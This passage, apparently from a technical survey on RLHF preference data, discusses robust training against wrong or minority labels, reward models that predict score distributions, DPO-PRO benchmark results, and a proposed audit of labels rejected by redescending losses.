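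Wrong labels do have this effect in other data. *DORO* (2021) tested worst-case training on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The researchers removed the training examples with the highest losses, then reversed 20% of the remaining labels. The reversed labels hardly affected ordinary training but made worst-case training much less accurate and less stable. *Contextures* (2025) describes the same kind of experiment with four groups defined by race and sex. On the original data, worst-case training was less accurate than ordinary training even for the worst-off group, which it should have helped most. The initial removal of high-loss examples applies the same rule as a cutoff, and *Contextures* concedes that such examples aren't necessarily outliers.

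#### Can training find neglected groups but ignore errors?

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) proposes a way to raise the weight of minorities without amplifying errors, which is to allow extra weight only for groups that simple features can describe. Random errors are scattered over the data, so no simple description covers them. On two image datasets with added random label noise, this method was much more accurate on the worst-performing group than one that raised the weight of all images the model fit poorly.

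*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead relies on how losses behave over the course of training. It argues that wrong labels produce erratic losses, while examples from neglected groups have consistently high ones. Even when 10 or 20% of image labels were wrong, raising the weight of high-loss images worked better than raising the weight of random ones.

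Both approaches use the pattern shared by labels from a neglected group. This would help protect the corrections in the example with 100 pairs, which all point towards truthfulness. However, both experiments used random errors. Raters who always pick the longer reply also produce a simple pattern, and their labels would have consistently high losses in a model that has learned to ignore length.

### Modelling the spread of judgements

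The designs described so far give each reply one score, at least within each group. A reply that everyone finds mediocre can therefore get the same score as one that most people like and some find offensive.

Some reward models therefore predict a distribution of scores. Fang and colleagues divide them into those that predict an average and a variance for each reply, those that predict the probabilities of several score categories, and those that combine several reward models. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) predicts a full distribution, which can have more than one peak. On data with repeated human ratings, its predictions more often had several peaks when raters disagreed more about a reply. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI judges to predict the full range of human judgements instead of one correct verdict.

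Preference labels alone don't determine the average and variance of each reply's score. If the scores of two replies follow normal distributions, a 70% preference for A fits an average gap of 0.52 with a combined standard deviation of 1 as well as it fits a gap of 5.2 with a standard deviation of 10. Fang and colleagues resolve this by adding rough quality labels, such as good, normal or bad, for individual replies. These labels come cheaply from other reward models or AI judges, which may favour the majority's taste.

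*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses a small set of reward functions that together reproduce the raters' split. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, functions with 70% of the total weight should also prefer A. The method needs information about how raters split, but not rater identities or predefined groups.

A developer can also use the split to prevent overconfidence. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO-PRO, which takes the share q of raters who prefer A and trains on the least favourable share within

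q ± √(ρq(1 − q)),

where ρ sets the width of the range. If the model favours A, the least favourable share is the lowest one. For a 70 to 30 pair with ρ = 0.1, the model therefore learns 56%, and for a 60 to 40 pair it learns 50%. A unanimous pair stays at 100%. This is the opposite of what redescending losses usually do to a split, since it understates the majority's preference and moves contested pairs towards a tie. When a pair has only one label, q is 0 or 1 and the method becomes ordinary DPO.

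Kim and colleagues compared DPO-PRO with DPO and Dr. DPO on preferences from a reward model, after mixing in different shares of reversed preferences. An AI judge gave these win rates in percent:

| Method | 0% reversed | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO (ρ = 0.03) | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |

DPO-PRO ranked first only when most preferences were reversed. The data then favour the wrong responses overall, so a method that learns less from them has an advantage. The redescending Dr. DPO did best in the first two columns and worst in the last, as one would expect if it reinforces whatever most labels favour.

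Even if the full distribution is kept, later training needs a rule for what the assistant should do with it, such as maximising the average score or avoiding replies that any sizeable group rates very low. The distribution also contains the raters' mistakes, and a second peak may come from people who misread the instructions.

### Using rejection to choose labels for review

A developer can use a redescending fit to find suspicious labels and have people review them. The final reward model then trains on all the labels except those the reviewers confirm as errors.

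Automatically removing suspect labels helps some datasets more than others. *WorldPM* (2025) reports training on votes from two question-and-answer websites after deleting every pair whose votes disagreed with an existing reward model's ranking. This improved results on all benchmarks for Quora, but for StackExchange the gains were smaller and clear only on one benchmark of objective questions. The paper attributes the difference to StackExchange's stricter quality control, so a filter that works on one source needs to be tested separately on another.

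*RLTHF* (2025) went further and reversed the labels that conflicted with its model's predictions, which were 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% in a set of Reddit summaries. Models trained with DPO on the reversed labels had higher win rates than models trained on the originals. This is part of the test needed for the claims about Hölder-DPO, but it doesn't compare reversing the labels with deleting them. As with Hölder-DPO, a higher win rate can't show that the original labels were wrong. *RLTHF* nevertheless used the reversed labels as ground truth in all its experiments.

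#### An audit of rejected labels

No published work seems to have carried out all of the audit proposed below. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) calls for audits of training pipelines before release, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit of how working conditions affect labels. Yeh and colleagues relabelled a small sample of Anthropic's data, but they didn't select labels that a loss had rejected.

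1. **List the rejected labels.** Fit a model with a redescending loss and a fixed cutoff, and save every label beyond it. Where possible, judge each rater's labels with a model trained on other people's labels.
2. **Compare rejection rates.** Calculate the share of labels rejected for each rater group, topic and individual rater. If a loss rejects 5% of labels overall but 30% of one group's labels on safety, those labels need review first.
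3. **Relabel a random sample.** Mix rejected labels with accepted ones and hide which is which. Show each pair to several new raters, including people from the original rater's group. Give them the original question and let them answer "no preference" or "both are bad".
4. **Ask the original raters again.** After a delay, have them repeat both rejected and accepted comparisons without seeing their earlier answers, then ask for a reason.

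The third step includes accepted labels because a redescending fit can't detect labelling errors that the model also makes. If new raters overturn many accepted labels that favour longer replies, the model has probably learned a shortcut.

The fourth step gives the retest error, which is the baseline for judging the rejected labels. Suppose raters choose wrongly with probability e each time, independently, and reverse a share v of their rejected labels on the second occasion. The share of rejected labels that were slips is then

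(v − e) / (1 − 2e).

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters changed 32% of their choices when asked again, which corresponds to a slip rate of e = 20% if all the changes were slips. If raters also reverse 32% of the labels the loss rejects, then 20% of those labels were slips, the same as in the rest of the data, and the loss is no better than random selection at picking out errors. If they reverse 68%, then 80% of the rejected labels were slips.

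The estimate is approximate, because slip rates vary between pairs and raters can repeat a misreading. The written reasons and the new raters' answers help find these repeated misreadings. A sample of 400 rejected labels gives each overall percentage a margin of error of about five points, so the first estimate is affordable even if the loss rejects tens of thousands of labels. Comparing groups requires a sample of similar size from each.

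Based on these results, the developer can also delete confirmed slips and add a better reply to pairs in which both replies are bad. Unless it conflicts with an explicit content rule, a label should keep full weight when its rater stands by it and others in the rater's group give the same label, even if most reviewers disagree.
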